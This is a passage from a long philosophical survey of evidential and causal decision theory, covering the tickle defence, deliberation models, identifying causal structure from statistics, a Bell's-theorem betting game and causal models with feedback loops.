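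Lewis pointed out a limit of this defence in 1981. He accepted that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge would not face a Newcomb problem. But people are often unsure how strong their desires are, or act partly from causes other than their beliefs and desires, and Lewis thought decision theory should advise them too.

### When conditioning and intervening coincide

The tickle defence is a special case of a more general argument that does not mention desires. EDT and CDT agree if an agent's beliefs include every probabilistic independence that its causal graph implies, and if the agent evaluates each option given all the inputs to its decision. The agent should ask what to expect if it chooses a after receiving inputs z, not just if it chooses a.

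To see why these conditions are enough, suppose z covers all the direct causes of the choice. Intervening deletes the choice's factor, P(a | z), from the factorised probability. Conditioning on both a and z divides by this factor, which has the same effect:

P(o | a, z) = [P(z) × P(a | z) × P(o | do(A=a), z)] ÷ [P(z) × P(a | z)] = P(o | do(A=a), z)

An evidentialist can therefore accept the causalist's shortcut of removing everything upstream of the choice from the causal graph. The shortcut is very useful because the upstream causes include all the reasoning that produced the decision, which is far too complicated for the agent to model. On this view, an arrow in the graph only summarises certain patterns in the agent's beliefs, and decision theory needs no separate account of causation.

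Critics object that different graphs can fit the same statistics, so the agent's probabilities may not determine a unique graph. The evidentialist can answer that including the agent's own decision as a variable distinguishes some of these graphs. Critics also object that knowing which variables are inputs to the decision is already causal knowledge. This objection seems less serious, since no agent can follow any decision theory without access to the information it bases its choice on.

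Options that the agent never takes cause a more technical problem. If P(a | z) = 0, the equation above divides by zero and the evidential value of a is undefined, but a causal model still gives a value for do(A=a). The table of smokers avoids this problem because a tenth of people act against their desires. If everyone who felt the desire smoked, there would be no abstainers in that group to compare them with. An evidentialist can assume that every agent has a tiny chance of choosing each option by accident, calculate the expected utilities, and let the chance shrink towards zero. This works as long as the answer does not depend on how the accidents happen.

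The hardest case for the general argument is an agent that cannot observe some of its inputs. The agent may wish it could condition on z, but if it does not know z, an evidentialist has no evident reason to disregard what the choice reveals about z. Cutting the arrow is then a substantive alternative to the evidential answer rather than a shortcut to it.

### Agents that cannot see their own inputs

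The post *Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes a version of the smoking example, meant to have no tickle, in which the agents are robots. Half of the robots love smoking and value it at +10. The others value it at −1 because of the cost. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys all of them, whether they smoke or not. Every robot values being destroyed at −100. Each robot's decisions depend on its preferences in the normal way, but the part that holds its beliefs cannot access those preferences or observe the decision being made.

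Suppose the robots follow EDT and occasionally smoke by accident. If smoke-lovers smoked freely, smoking would be a near-certain sign that a robot was on the hunter's list, so they would prefer to abstain. But they would prefer to smoke if they only ever smoked by accident, because smoking would then not be evidence of being on the list. They therefore settle on smoking one and a half times as often as they would by accident alone. At that rate, 60% of robots that smoke are smoke-lovers, compared with about 50% of robots that do not. The extra ten percentage points lower a smoker's expected utility by 10, which exactly cancels the pleasure of smoking. Smoke-lovers hardly ever smoke, even though smoking would not make the hunter any more likely to destroy them. A smoke-lover that follows CDT smokes and gains 10 units.

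The post uses such examples to make a tentative case for CDT. An ideal agent could condition on all its inputs, and both theories would then give it the same answer. An agent that cannot do this can make up for the missing information by cutting the links that the information would have made irrelevant.

A commenter on the post offers a counterexample in which not knowing one's own preferences seems to hurt CDT. This time smoking is worth +10 to a smoke-lover that the hunter then destroys, but −90 to one that survives, because the survivor becomes very ill. Smoking is worth −100 to every other robot, abstaining is worth 0 to all of them, and being destroyed doesn't matter in itself. A smoke-lover that follows CDT gives itself a 50% chance of being on the list, so smoking has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, and it abstains. One that follows EDT reasons that only smoke-lovers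 have a reason to smoke, so if it smokes, it is almost certainly on the list and can expect to gain 10.

Another reader defends CDT with a story about a magic sword, which helps good people do heroic things and curses evil people with a lifelong itch. Someone who doesn't know whether she is good, and believes that most people are evil, seems right to leave the sword alone. In practice, she might notice a warm feeling when she imagines using the sword for good, and infer that she is good. That feeling would be a tickle, which the robots don't have.

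These robots are an extreme case, and the post's author calls them badly designed. They calculate with their real preferences while treating those preferences as unknown, so an evidentialist may blame the design rather than evidential decision theory. But people also misjudge what they want, and for them the two theories can give different answers in the way Lewis described.

### Deliberation as a source of self-knowledge

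An agent that is at first unsure what it wants may learn more by deliberating. In the 1980s, Skyrms modelled an agent whose confidence that it will choose each option changes as it deliberates. The agent continually shifts towards the option with the higher expected utility by its current estimate. Skyrms also assumed that the agent's choice and the contents of the box become less correlated as the agent grows more certain of what it will do, because by then it has learned what its desires favour.

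Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains why an evidentialist in Skyrms's model need not end up taking both boxes. EDT favours one box only if taking it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.1 percentage points, since a 0.001 chance of $1,000,000 is worth the same as the extra $1,000. An undecided agent sees a much larger difference and leans towards one box. As it becomes more confident of taking one box, the difference shrinks, and eventually taking both boxes looks better. If the agent then becomes less confident, the difference grows again. So the agent stays fairly sure that it will take one box but never becomes certain.

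Huttegger removes the assumption that the correlation disappears only when the agent is certain of its choice. In his model, the probability of the million given one box and its probability given both boxes converge while the agent is still deliberating. Suppose they start at 0.9 and 0.1. The agent at first becomes more inclined to take one box. Once the two probabilities differ by less than 0.001, it becomes more inclined to take both, and it ends up certain of doing so. EDT then agrees with CDT from almost any starting point, regardless of exactly how fast the probabilities converge.

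The result depends heavily on the convergence, which Huttegger builds into the model. He thinks this assumption is reasonable for an agent that acts "with integrity", meaning that its choice depends only on its beliefs, its desires and a decision rule it accepts as correct, but not for an agent that thinks the predictor knows more about how it decides than the agent could discover by reflection. In the second case, deliberation may leave a large enough correlation for an evidentialist to take one box. Huttegger regards such an agent as divided, because it believes that hidden factors, as well as its reasons, influence its choice. He adds that a causal decision theorist in this position is no less divided, and may choose correctly for the wrong reasons.

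Huttegger also answers Lewis's complaint about imperfect agents. He argues that CDT needs beliefs about all the relevant causal relationships, which an imperfect agent may find just as hard to form as beliefs about its own desires. He concludes that we should compare the theories at their best to learn which is the better guide. This is a fair defense of EDT as an ideal, but it does not help a person who has to decide now and cannot tell how strong her craving is.

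The agreement may also fail to extend beyond Newcomb's problem. Khan applied Huttegger's model to Death in Damascus, where Death has predicted which city a traveller will be in and she wants to be in the other one. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo at a small cost. If she treats the prediction as 99% reliable and adjusts the two conditional probabilities equally, she ends up assigning a probability of 0.5 to Death being in each city, whatever she does. An evidentialist traveller then stays to avoid the cost of the journey. One well-known deliberative version of CDT instead recommends using a chance device that makes her flee with probability 0.474. Khan shows that the evidentialist can reach this answer only if her probabilities converge along a particular route and at a suitable speed, and there is no clear reason why they should.

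### When the best option is to leave things alone

If an evidentialist with enough self-knowledge can match CDT's recommendations, decision theory might not need causal information. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* mentions that this idea is attractive because philosophers have often found causation obscure. Bertrand Russell wanted to remove the word "cause" from philosophical vocabulary. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that decision theory still needs causal information, even where no common cause or predictor misleads the agent.

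His example is a computer that works well apart from an occasional freeze. The owner knows nothing about repairs, and there is no repair shop nearby. It seems obvious that she should leave the computer alone, because doing so won't change how likely it is to work, and trying to fix it will make it less likely to work. She can reach this conclusion from those two claims even if she has no precise probabilities.

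An evidentialist would naturally take the first claim to mean that the probability of the computer working, given that she leaves it alone, equals the unconditional probability. She would take the second to mean that its probability given any other option is lower. But the unconditional probability is an average of the conditional ones, weighted by how likely the options are. Vassend does not assume that agents actually assign probabilities to their own acts, only that their other probabilities must be compatible with some such assignment. If that assignment gives interference any positive probability, the average must be lower than the probability given that she leaves the computer alone, so she cannot accept both claims in this form, though she could if she were certain to leave it alone.

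The causal version of the argument uses two probability distributions, one for the system left alone and one for the system after an intervention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine works only when a valve matches the pressure, which is equally likely to be high or low. The pressure sets the valve correctly 90% of the time, so the machine works 90% of the time if left alone. If someone forces the valve into either position, it no longer responds to the pressure, and the machine works only half of the time. The natural causes of the valve's position carry useful information, which an intervention destroys. Vassend thinks that interventionists have overlooked such cases because they tend to treat every decision as an intervention.

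An evidentialist can reject the first claim and say that leaving the computer alone makes it more likely to work than it was before the owner decided. In Vassend's example, the computer has worked in two-thirds of past weeks. Suppose it would work with probability 1/3 if the owner tried to fix it, and she thinks she is as likely to try as not. Her unconditional probability that it will work next week is then 1/2, and leaving it alone raises this to 2/3. Vassend objects that the owner can no longer base her unconditional probability on the computer's past record, and must predict her own behaviour before she can form an opinion about her computer.

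Vassend also considers an evidentialist who adopts whatever conditional probabilities give the right recommendation, without explaining where they come from. He replies that this would remove any real difference between evidential and causal decision theory, since the evidentialist could stipulate that the probability of cancer given smoking equals its probability under do(smoke).

These replies do not show that EDT gives the wrong advice about the computer. The evidentialist can apply the past record to leaving it alone, because the record comes from weeks in which nobody tried to repair it. She then compares 2/3 with 1/3 and leaves it alone, without needing an unconditional probability. Vassend's argument is more persuasive as a point about explanation. The owner's reason for doing nothing is that doing nothing would not affect the computer, and an evidentialist cannot express that reason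 just by saying that the probability stays the same.

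## Must the agent know the causal structure?

The computer owner knew that leaving the machine alone would not affect it. Agents often know less. They may have records of which things tend to occur together without knowing what causes what, and some causal questions cannot be answered from such records, however many there are.

### Graphs that fit the same statistics

Suppose a survey asks people whether they exercise, whether they sleep well and whether they are usually in a good mood, and half of them say they exercise. Of those who exercise, 80% sleep well, compared with 20% of those who don't. In both groups, 80% of good sleepers are usually in a good mood, compared with 20% of bad sleepers. So 68% of people who exercise are usually in a good mood (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 32% of people who don't.

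These figures fit a chain in which exercise improves sleep and sleep improves mood. They fit equally well with the reverse chain, in which a good mood helps people sleep and sleeping well gives them the energy to exercise. In both graphs, exercise and mood are independent given sleep. Bayes' theorem converts the probabilities for one chain into probabilities for the other, which here are the same 80% and 20%. A third graph, in which sleep influences both exercise and mood, also fits.

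The graphs give different advice. Suppose a good mood is worth 10 to someone and exercising costs her 2.

| Causal structure | Expected utility of exercising | Expected utility of not exercising |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise → sleep → mood | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Mood → sleep → exercise | 3 | 5 |

On the second graph, exercising leaves her chance of a good mood at 50%, so it would only make her worse off. Conditioning on the survey figures gives 4.8 and 3.2 on either graph.

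Survey data can still rule out some graphs. If exercise and mood each influenced sleep and had no other connection, people who exercised would be in a good mood no more often than anyone else. But no amount of survey data can distinguish between the three graphs that fit it. An experiment could distinguish the first from the other two. If a coin flip decides who exercises, 68% of those who exercise will be in a good mood if the first graph is correct, and 50% if either of the others is.

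Schenone (2017), in *Causality*, gives an example from economics. Suppose education and lifetime earnings are independent given ability. Ability may cause both, or education may increase ability, which then increases earnings. Making someone stay in education would raise their earnings only in the second case.

### Two rounds of treatment for HIV

Even an agent who knows the graph can go wrong by conditioning on the wrong variables. Doctors treat HIV with HAART (highly active antiretroviral therapy), a combination of drugs. Suppose researchers randomly choose half the patients in a study to receive HAART at the start. Later they measure every patient's vital signs, and doctors use the results to decide who receives HAART in a second period. Some patients then die. A new patient arrives from the same population, and a doctor has to plan treatment for both periods before the patient's vital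 signs are measured.

In the graph, the first treatment influences the vital signs and the risk of death. The vital signs influence the second treatment, which also affects the risk of death. The patient's unobserved underlying health influences the vital signs and the risk of death.

Suppose there are 2,000 patients, and half of each group are frail. Without treatment, 70% of frail patients and 30% of robust patients die, and each round of HAART lowers the risk of death by 10 percentage points. Among patients who don't get the first treatment, 90% of the frail and 50% of the robust have poor vital signs. Among those who get it, the figures are 60% and 20%. Doctors give the second treatment to 90% of patients with poor vital signs and 10% of those with good ones. The researchers, who can't tell who is frail, would record the following deaths.

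| First treatment | Vital signs | Deaths with second treatment | Deaths without second treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Poor | 144 of 360 (40%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Yes | Good | 14 of 60 (23.3%) | 180 of 540 (33.3%) |
| No | Poor | 288 of 630 (45.7%) | 39 of 70 (55.7%) |
| No | Good | 8 of 30 (26.7%) | 99 of 270 (36.7%) |

A doctor who conditions only on the treatments finds that 158 of the 420 patients given both treatments died (37.6%), compared with 200 of the 580 given only the first (34.5%). The second treatment looks harmful because doctors gave it mostly to people who were already ill.

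Comparing patients with the same vital signs solves this problem, but it creates another if the doctor also judges the first treatment this way. Overall, 55% of patients have poor vital signs. If the doctor weights the rows by this figure for every plan, the estimated risk is 32.5% with both treatments and 37.1% with only the second. The first treatment then seems to lower the risk by 4.6 points instead of 10. The vital signs are partly an effect of the first treatment, so patients with the same readings are not comparable. Among patients with poor vital signs, 75% of those who had the first treatment are frail, compared with 64% of those who did not. A patient who considered the side effects of the first treatment as bad as a 6-point increase in risk would wrongly refuse it.

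The graph shows which weights to use. Researchers randomised the first treatment, so its effect on the vital signs can be read directly from the records. Let a₀ and a₁ be the two treatment decisions and v the vital signs:

P(death | do(a₀), do(a₁)) = the sum over v of P(v | a₀) × P(death | a₀, v, a₁)

For a patient who receives both treatments, this gives 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 23.3% = 30%. It gives 40% for either treatment alone and 50% for neither. These are the true risks, and the doctor has calculated them without observing anyone's underlying health.

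An evidentialist can object that the 37.6% death rate comes from patients whose doctors had seen their vital signs. The new doctor chooses a plan before seeing any, so her choice is not a sign that the patient is ill, and the probability of death given that *she* chooses both treatments need not be 37.6%. This is a good reply to the charge that EDT must recommend withholding the second treatment. But the doctor still has to decide which frequencies apply to the new patient. The death rates in each row apply, and so does the effect of the first treatment on vital signs, but the proportion of sick patients among those who had the second treatment does not. If she uses a causal graph to decide this, she needs the same causal information as a causal decision theorist.

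### When hidden causes make the effect impossible to calculate

The calculation works because underlying health influences the second treatment only through vital signs that the researchers recorded. If doctors had also based that treatment on how ill patients looked, without recording it, the records would not determine the treatment's effect.

The smoking figures from the first section show how little an agent may be able to infer without knowing the causal structure. Of 1,000 people, 320 smoked and 112 of these got cancer, while 88 of the 680 abstainers got cancer. Suppose nobody can observe the lesion, and smoking may or may not also affect cancer directly. If everyone had smoked, the 112 smokers would still have got cancer, but anywhere from none to all of the 680 abstainers could have got it too. The probability of cancer under do(smoke) therefore lies somewhere between 11.2% and 79.2%.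 By the same reasoning, its probability under do(abstain) lies between 8.8% and 40.8%. So smoking could be very harmful or could even prevent cancer, and collecting more data of the same kind would not narrow these ranges.

A hidden common cause does not always have this result. Suppose a folk remedy protects against stomach cancer only by introducing certain gut bacteria. People who try the remedy may differ from others in some unobserved way that affects their risk of cancer, but this difference has no other influence on the bacteria. Researchers can then calculate the effect in two steps. They first find how much the remedy changes the probability of having the bacteria. They then find how much the bacteria change the risk of cancer, comparing people who made the same choice about the remedy so that the hidden difference does not distort the result. With a for the choice, w for the bacteria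 and y for cancer:

P(y | do(a)) = the sum over w of P(w | a) × [the sum over a′ of P(y | w, a′) × P(a′)]

The two steps assume that certain arrows are absent from the causal graph. If the remedy also worked in some other way, or the hidden difference affected the bacteria directly, the formula could give the wrong answer, and the agent might not be able to detect the mistake from the records alone.

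### Averaging over causal hypotheses

So an agent may have good statistics and still not know the causal structure. It can still choose with the formula of Lewis and Skyrms, which averages over dependency hypotheses (K) using the agent's present credence in each:

Causal expected utility of a = the sum over K of P(K) × [the sum over o of P(o | a, K) × U(o)]

*Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (Cavalcanti, 2009) compares this formula with the evidential one, which uses P(K | a) instead. Only the evidential weights change with the option.

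In the exercise example, the hypotheses are the causal graphs, and do(A=a) gives the expected utility of each act within each graph. Let q be the woman's credence in the chain from exercise to mood, with the rest of her credence on the graphs where exercise has no effect on mood. Exercising has an expected utility of 4.8q + 3(1 − q), and not exercising has an expected utility of 3.2q + 5(1 − q). Exercising is better if q is greater than 5/9, or about 56%. She doesn't need to know which graph is true or have a precise credence, as long as she can tell whether q is above or below 5/9.

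The agent shouldn't change the weights because of the act itself, but she should still learn from its results. Suppose q is 0.5, so that exercising is slightly the worse option, but she tries it for a while because of a coin flip and ends up in a good mood. This result had a probability of 0.68 if exercise improves mood and 0.5 if it doesn't. Her credence that it does should therefore rise to (0.5 × 0.68) ÷ (0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.58, which is enough to make exercise the better option.

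Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2018), in *A Guiding Principle for Causal Decision Problems*, describe an artificial agent that learns in a similar way. It treats its current beliefs about the causal model as true, chooses the act most likely to produce the desired result, and updates its beliefs after seeing what happens. They tested it in a simulation where a doctor must find the best treatment for a patient. Over 100 rounds it earned slightly more on average than Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of acts from experience without a causal model, and over 200 rounds the two were about equal. But the agent was given the structure of the causal graph and had to learn only the probabilities. The paper leaves the case of a completely unknown model to future work and does not prove that the method always finds the best act.

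### When an intervention is evidence about the chances

An agent who conditions on interventions instead of ordinary acts still cannot always let the weights change, even though an intervention is independent of everything it does not affect. In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz gives a counterexample based on a 2017 paper by Stern. The counterexample turns the two meteorologists' forecasts from earlier into a decision.

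A common cause influences both whether an agent smokes and a later outcome O, such as good health. Smoking has no effect on O. A further variable, I, can determine the agent's choice independently of the common cause, so it counts as an intervention. The agent is sure of all this but gives equal credence to two hypotheses about the chances. On H1, I=1 and O=1 each have a chance of 0.9. On H2, each has a chance of 0.1. I and O are independent on both hypotheses.

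Before the intervention, the agent gives the good outcome a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and it gives I=1 the same probability. Learning that I=1 makes H1 more likely:

P(H1 | I=1) = (0.9 × 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.9

The probability of the good outcome rises with it:

P(O=1 | I=1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If the intervention variable I has only one other value, which produces the other choice, the probability of the good outcome given that value is 0.18. An agent who valued the outcome at 100 units and conditioned on interventions would give up almost 64 units to make the first choice rather than the second, despite being certain that neither choice affects the outcome. Schwarz takes this to refute Glymour and Meek's suggestion that CDT is Jeffrey's formula applied to interventions.

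Stern repairs this by putting the intervention inside the formula of Lewis and Skyrms, as in the exercise example. The agent conditions on do(A=a) within each causal model but keeps its original credences in the models. The good outcome then has probability 0.5 whichever option the agent considers.

Schwarz calls this formula "doubly causal" because it fixes the weights and removes the arrows pointing into the act. His proposal to do without interventions, described earlier, relies on fixing the weights alone, which works only if the hypotheses are detailed enough.

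In the smoking example, whether the agent needs the intervention depends on how detailed its hypotheses are. An agent with a single hypothesis, on which the lesion has probability 0.2, still needs it, because conditioning on smoking would make the lesion more likely. An agent with two hypotheses, one on which it has the lesion and one on which it does not, can simply condition on smoking, because smoking makes no difference to the risk of cancer on either hypothesis. Schwarz later had doubts about using ordinary causal models in this way, so an agent that relies on such models is safer with Stern's formula.

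### What an agent's bets reveal about its causal beliefs

All of this assumes that the agent has definite causal beliefs. Decision theorists often define an agent's probabilities by the bets it would accept, and Schenone extends this approach to causation. His agent first chooses a policy, which sets some variables and leaves the rest to nature, and then bets on the rest. The policies matter because the agent may bet differently after setting a variable than after observing it, as with the flame on the gas grill.

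On Schenone's definition, one variable causes another if setting the first changes how the agent would bet on the second while a policy holds everything else fixed. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and values money in the same way under every policy, and that the agent regards every combination of the variables' values as possible. He also assumes that no common causes are missing from the model. An agent who suspects an unknown cause can include a variable for it without knowing what it is. Schenone then adds three axioms.

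1. In any set of variables, at least one has no cause in the set. This rules out loops.
2. However many of a variable's causes the agent has observed or set, the remaining ones still give it information about that variable.
3. If neither of two variables causes the other, they are independent given the causes of both.

Schenone proves that, under his background assumptions, an agent satisfies these axioms if and only if an acyclic graph represents its beliefs under every policy, and that this graph is unique. The agent's bets include bets on what would happen if someone set each variable, so they can distinguish the two chains linking exercise and mood that survey data could not.

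The do-formulas describe the agent's beliefs only if those beliefs satisfy a fourth axiom. Once the agent knows the values of all of a variable's causes, its beliefs about that variable must not depend on whether it observed those values or set them. Suppose Alex thinks that people learn less from a degree when someone forces them to take it. His beliefs may still fit a single acyclic graph, but a calculation with do(degree) that uses data on willing students will overestimate how much a forced student gains. Knowing which arrows exist is therefore not enough, because the mechanisms must also work the same way under intervention.

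The axioms do not fit an agent who is unsure which way the arrows point. For the woman who is undecided between the two chains, with her mood held fixed, setting exercise changes her bets about sleep, because the first chain may be right. Setting sleep also changes her bets about exercise, because the second may be right. By Schenone's definition, she treats each as a cause of the other, which violates the first axiom. Her uncertainty seems reasonable, so it is better to read the axioms as rules for each hypothesis she considers than as rules for her beliefs as a whole. She can satisfy them within each chain and then average as before.

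If an agent satisfies every axiom, its bets reveal a consistent set of causal beliefs, but those beliefs may still be false.

### When no experiment can settle the structure

An experiment that uses coin flips to decide who exercises could show whether exercise improves mood. But Cavalcanti describes a decision in which no experiment could identify the correct causal structure, because all the structures that physicists disagree about predict the same results.

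In his story, Alice is in Amsterdam with a long row of numbered boxes, and her friend Charlie is in Brisbane with a matching row. Each box has a red button and a green button. Pressing one releases a marble of that colour marked +1 or −1, and the other marble is destroyed. Alice and Charlie press their buttons at the same moment, so no signal can pass between the boxes in time. A game-show host multiplies the two numbers from each pair of boxes, averages the products for each combination of colours, and calculates

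F = average(red, red) + average(red, green) + average(green, red) − average(green, green)

where the first colour is Alice's and the second is Charlie's. Alice wins $1,000,000 if F is more than 2.8 and nothing if it isn't. She can also refuse to play and take $1,000. She has watched the show many times and knows that almost everyone who plays wins.

Suppose the numbers are already on the marbles. Call Alice's numbers r and g and Charlie's R and G. For each pair of boxes, the expression that F averages is

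r × (R + G) + g × (R − G)

R and G are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. The expression is therefore always 2 or −2, and if the presses are unrelated to the numbers, F should be no more than about 2. The host explains that F is higher because the boxes somehow predicted which buttons the players would press. Alice cannot change the numbers by pressing a button, so if she follows CDT, she ignores the correlation, expects F to be at most 2, and takes the $1,000.

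Physicists can build this game with pairs of entangled particles, whose measured properties are correlated even when the particles are far apart. The buttons correspond to the choice of measurement and the marbles to the results. Quantum mechanics allows F to reach 2√2, or about 2.83. John Bell showed in 1964 that no theory can match the quantum predictions if it explains the results by local causes that are independent of the choice of measurement. Cavalcanti considers four other explanations of the results.

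| Hypothesis | Explanation of the correlations | Highest value of F that CDT expects |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal correlation | They have no causal explanation | 2 |
| Nonlocal causation | One measurement affects the distant result | 2√2 |
| Superdeterminism | Earlier events influence both the particles and the choice of measurements | 2 |
| Retrocausality | The choice of measurements affects the particles' earlier state | 2√2 |

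Let ε be Alice's total credence in the hypotheses that limit F to 2. Her expected value of F is then at most 2ε + 2√2(1 − ε), which is below 2√2 whenever ε > 0. Playing repeatedly will not change ε, because all four hypotheses predict the same observations. Choosing the buttons with a coin would not help either, since superdeterminism implies that earlier events also influenced the coin.

Cavalcanti concludes that CDT is either wrong or makes a rational agent's bets depend on metaphysical hypotheses that no observation can test. A causal decision theorist can accept the second conclusion and say, as Lewis did of Newcomb's problem, that the game rewards irrational people. The theorist can also ignore very unlikely hypotheses, just as nobody refuses a cup of tea in case drinking it destroys the universe. Cavalcanti replies that *not* drinking the tea is equally unlikely to destroy the universe,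 so the two hypotheses cancel out. Superdeterminism has no such counterpart, and it has some merit because it respects the limits that relativity seems to place on causes.

The classification of acausal correlation is also open to doubt. If the correlations have no further explanation, a causal decision theorist could include the quantum probabilities in the dependency hypothesis. Alice's choice of button would then affect how likely her marble is to match Charlie's, and under CDT she would expect the quantum value. But Cavalcanti's argument can still proceed with only some credence in superdeterminism.

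A more serious weakness is that Alice's expected value of F does not determine whether she should play. She wins if F passes a threshold, and the same hypothesis holds for all the boxes. If ε is 0.01, she is 99% confident in hypotheses on which she is almost certain to win. Playing is then worth about $990,000 to her, so CDT tells her to play unless the host offers more than that to refuse, perhaps $995,000. Cavalcanti is right that such an offer exists for any ε above zero, but here Alice would give up an almost certain million for only $5,000 less. A small credence in the wrong causal structure leads to a correspondingly small mistake.

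An agent can therefore choose by intervention without knowing the causal structure for certain. It needs a set of causal hypotheses, a credence in each that does not depend on the option it is considering, and an estimate of what each option would do under each hypothesis. If all the plausible hypotheses favour the same option, the agent does not need to decide between them. The greater danger is leaving out the true hypothesis. Someone who reads the survey and never considers that mood might affect exercise will give the first chain a credence of 1, and may take up running for a benefit that does not exist.

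## Why must the causal graph have no loops?

The two opposite causal chains that fitted the exercise survey could both be right, although the woman deciding whether to exercise assumed that only one was. Exercise may improve her sleep and therefore her mood, and a good mood may make her more likely to exercise. Her causal graph would then contain a loop, and a calculation with do(A=a) might not have a definite answer.

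### One solution, two solutions or none

In some causal models, chance enters only through outside variables, such as error terms, and an exact equation determines every other variable. Huber's *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning* states as a basic fact that such a model, if acyclic, has exactly one solution for each setting of the outside variables. We can find it by working out the variables that depend only on outside ones, then the variables that depend on those, and so on through the graph. Probabilities for the outside variables therefore determine the probability of every outcome. Intervening removes arrows and cannot create a loop, so the same method works after an intervention.

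A loop has no variable to start from. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two variables. If x = y and y = x, any number is a solution, but if x = y + 1 and y = x, there is no solution.

An invented bank run shows what this means for a choice. A journalist is deciding whether to publish a rumour about bank Y. If she does, the depositors will panic and the bank will fail. Bank Z has lent Y so much money that it fails if Y does, and Y depends on Z for its funding, so it fails if Z does. Let A=1 mean that she publishes, and let Y=1 and Z=1 mean that the banks fail:

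Y = 1 if A = 1 or Z = 1, and otherwise Y = 0

Z = Y

If she publishes, both banks fail. If she doesn't, the equations require only that Y and Z have the same value, so either both banks survive or both fail, each because of the other. Suppose the story is worth 10 to her and the double failure −100. Publishing then has an expected utility of −90. Not publishing has an expected utility of −100r, where r is the probability of the solution in which both banks fail. She should publish if r is above 0.9, but the model does not specify r. Setting r to 0 because nothing would start the run may be a sensible way to select a solution, but it adds an assumption that is not in the equations.

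A regulator who could set Y directly would not have this problem. Rescuing Y removes the equation that made Y depend on Z, and under the remaining equation, Z survives too. Intervening on a variable inside a loop cuts that loop, so only loops elsewhere in the graph cause trouble. An intervention can even create a solution where there was none, as Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016) point out in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, an earlier draft of the same work. For example, x = y + 1 and y = x have no joint solution, but setting x to 5 replaces the first equation and makes y equal 5.

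The opposite can happen too. Suppose the journalist has always published every rumour she hears. The system then has one solution, in which both banks fail, but it has two under do(A=0). Someone could know exactly how such a system behaves in practice and still be unable to predict the result of an option nobody has tried.

Some options leave the equations with no solution. Suppose a museum is normally crowded, but visitors stay away if they expect a crowd and come if they expect a quiet day. The director is deciding whether to publish a daily forecast that is always accurate. A forecast of a crowd would keep everyone away, and a forecast of a quiet day would bring everyone in, so no published forecast can be accurate. The equations for publishing therefore contradict each other, and that option has no expected utility.

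### Two ways of dealing with feedback

The first remedy is to divide the feedback into time steps. Bongers and colleagues give the example of a product's price, which depends on the quantities supplied and demanded, while those quantities depend on the price. They explain that the underlying process has no loops over time. Loops appear when a modeller approximates the process or describes only the equilibrium where it settles.

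For instance, if the museum's forecast is a report of yesterday's attendance, crowded and quiet days alternate. This is a definite prediction, and it explains why the original equations had no solution, since attendance never settles at one level.

In the bank example, let each bank's state tomorrow depend on both banks' states today, and assume a failed bank never recovers. If both are sound this morning and the journalist doesn't publish, both remain sound. If one has already failed in secret, the other will fail too. The missing number r is therefore the probability that a bank has already failed. If r is 2%, not publishing has an expected utility of −2, compared with −90 for publishing.

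To use this remedy, an agent has to know more about the system, including its starting state, and specify more precisely what she is choosing. The woman who might take up exercise could be deciding about today or about every day this year. If she sets only today's exercise, her mood can still influence whether she exercises tomorrow, whereas setting every day's exercise cuts all the arrows from mood to exercise. These two choices can have quite different effects, which the loop in the original graph obscured.

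The second remedy is to keep the loops and find out when they are harmless. Bongers and colleagues define an intervention as a change to the equations, whether or not those equations have a solution. An intervention therefore always produces a new model, but that model may have several solutions or none. They call a class of models that avoid this problem simple. A model is simple if, for every set of its variables, fixing all the others leaves exactly one solution for that set. All acyclic models are simple, and a simple model stays simple after any intervention that fixes the values of variables, so every option has exactly one probability distribution over outcomes. The bank model is not simple, because fixing A at 0 leaves two solutions for Y and Z.

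Two cafés that watch each other's prices provide an example of a harmless loop. Café P charges 10 plus half of Q's price, and café Q charges 4 plus half of P's price. P's landlord is deciding whether to raise the rent, which would make P add 3 to its price:

p = 10 + a + q/2

q = 4 + p/2

Substituting the second equation into the first gives p = 16 + 4a/3. P charges 16 and Q charges 12 if the landlord leaves the rent alone (a = 0), and they charge 20 and 14 if he raises it (a = 3). P's price rises by 4 instead of 3 because Q responds and P responds to Q. The landlord can compare his options in the usual way, without breaking the loop.

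But he can't use the product formula from the first section, because it relies on the causal Markov condition, which can fail in models with loops. Bongers and colleagues replace that condition with a more general one that all simple models satisfy, but the landlord still has to solve the equations together instead of multiplying one factor for each variable.

Even when the equations have a unique solution, the system may never reach it. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (2024) describes the loops that simple models permit as weak, but the definition of a simple model does not limit the size of the effects. Suppose each café adds *twice* the other's price to its fixed amount. The model is still simple, and its equations still have exactly one solution, with prices of −6 and −8. In reality, each increase would provoke a larger one and the prices would keep rising,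 so a landlord who relied on the solution would be badly wrong.

Acyclicity is therefore a safe condition for choosing by intervention, but it is stricter than the calculation requires. An agent can still choose this way when the graph has a loop, if each option leads to a single probability distribution over outcomes and the system would actually settle into that distribution.

### Loops through the agent

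A crystal ball that shows an agent an effect of her own choice creates a causal loop. The choice influences the effect, the effect influences the image in the ball, and the image may influence the choice. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow uses "foreknowledge" only for cases like this, where a future event causes a belief about that event. Knowing that it will snow in Toronto next winter does not count, because past winters cause that belief.

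Backward causation need not create a loop. If pressing a button today lit a lamp yesterday, the arrow from the button to the lamp would point back in time. A loop would arise only if the lamp also affected whether the agent pressed the button, perhaps because she saw it lit.

Suppose an infallible oracle announces which of two boxes an agent will take. If the agent always does the opposite of what she hears, the equations have no solution, as at the museum. If she always complies, there are two solutions, as with the banks. Intervening on her choice solves both problems because the choice is inside the loop. The intervention removes the arrow from the announcement to the choice, and the choice then determines the announcement.

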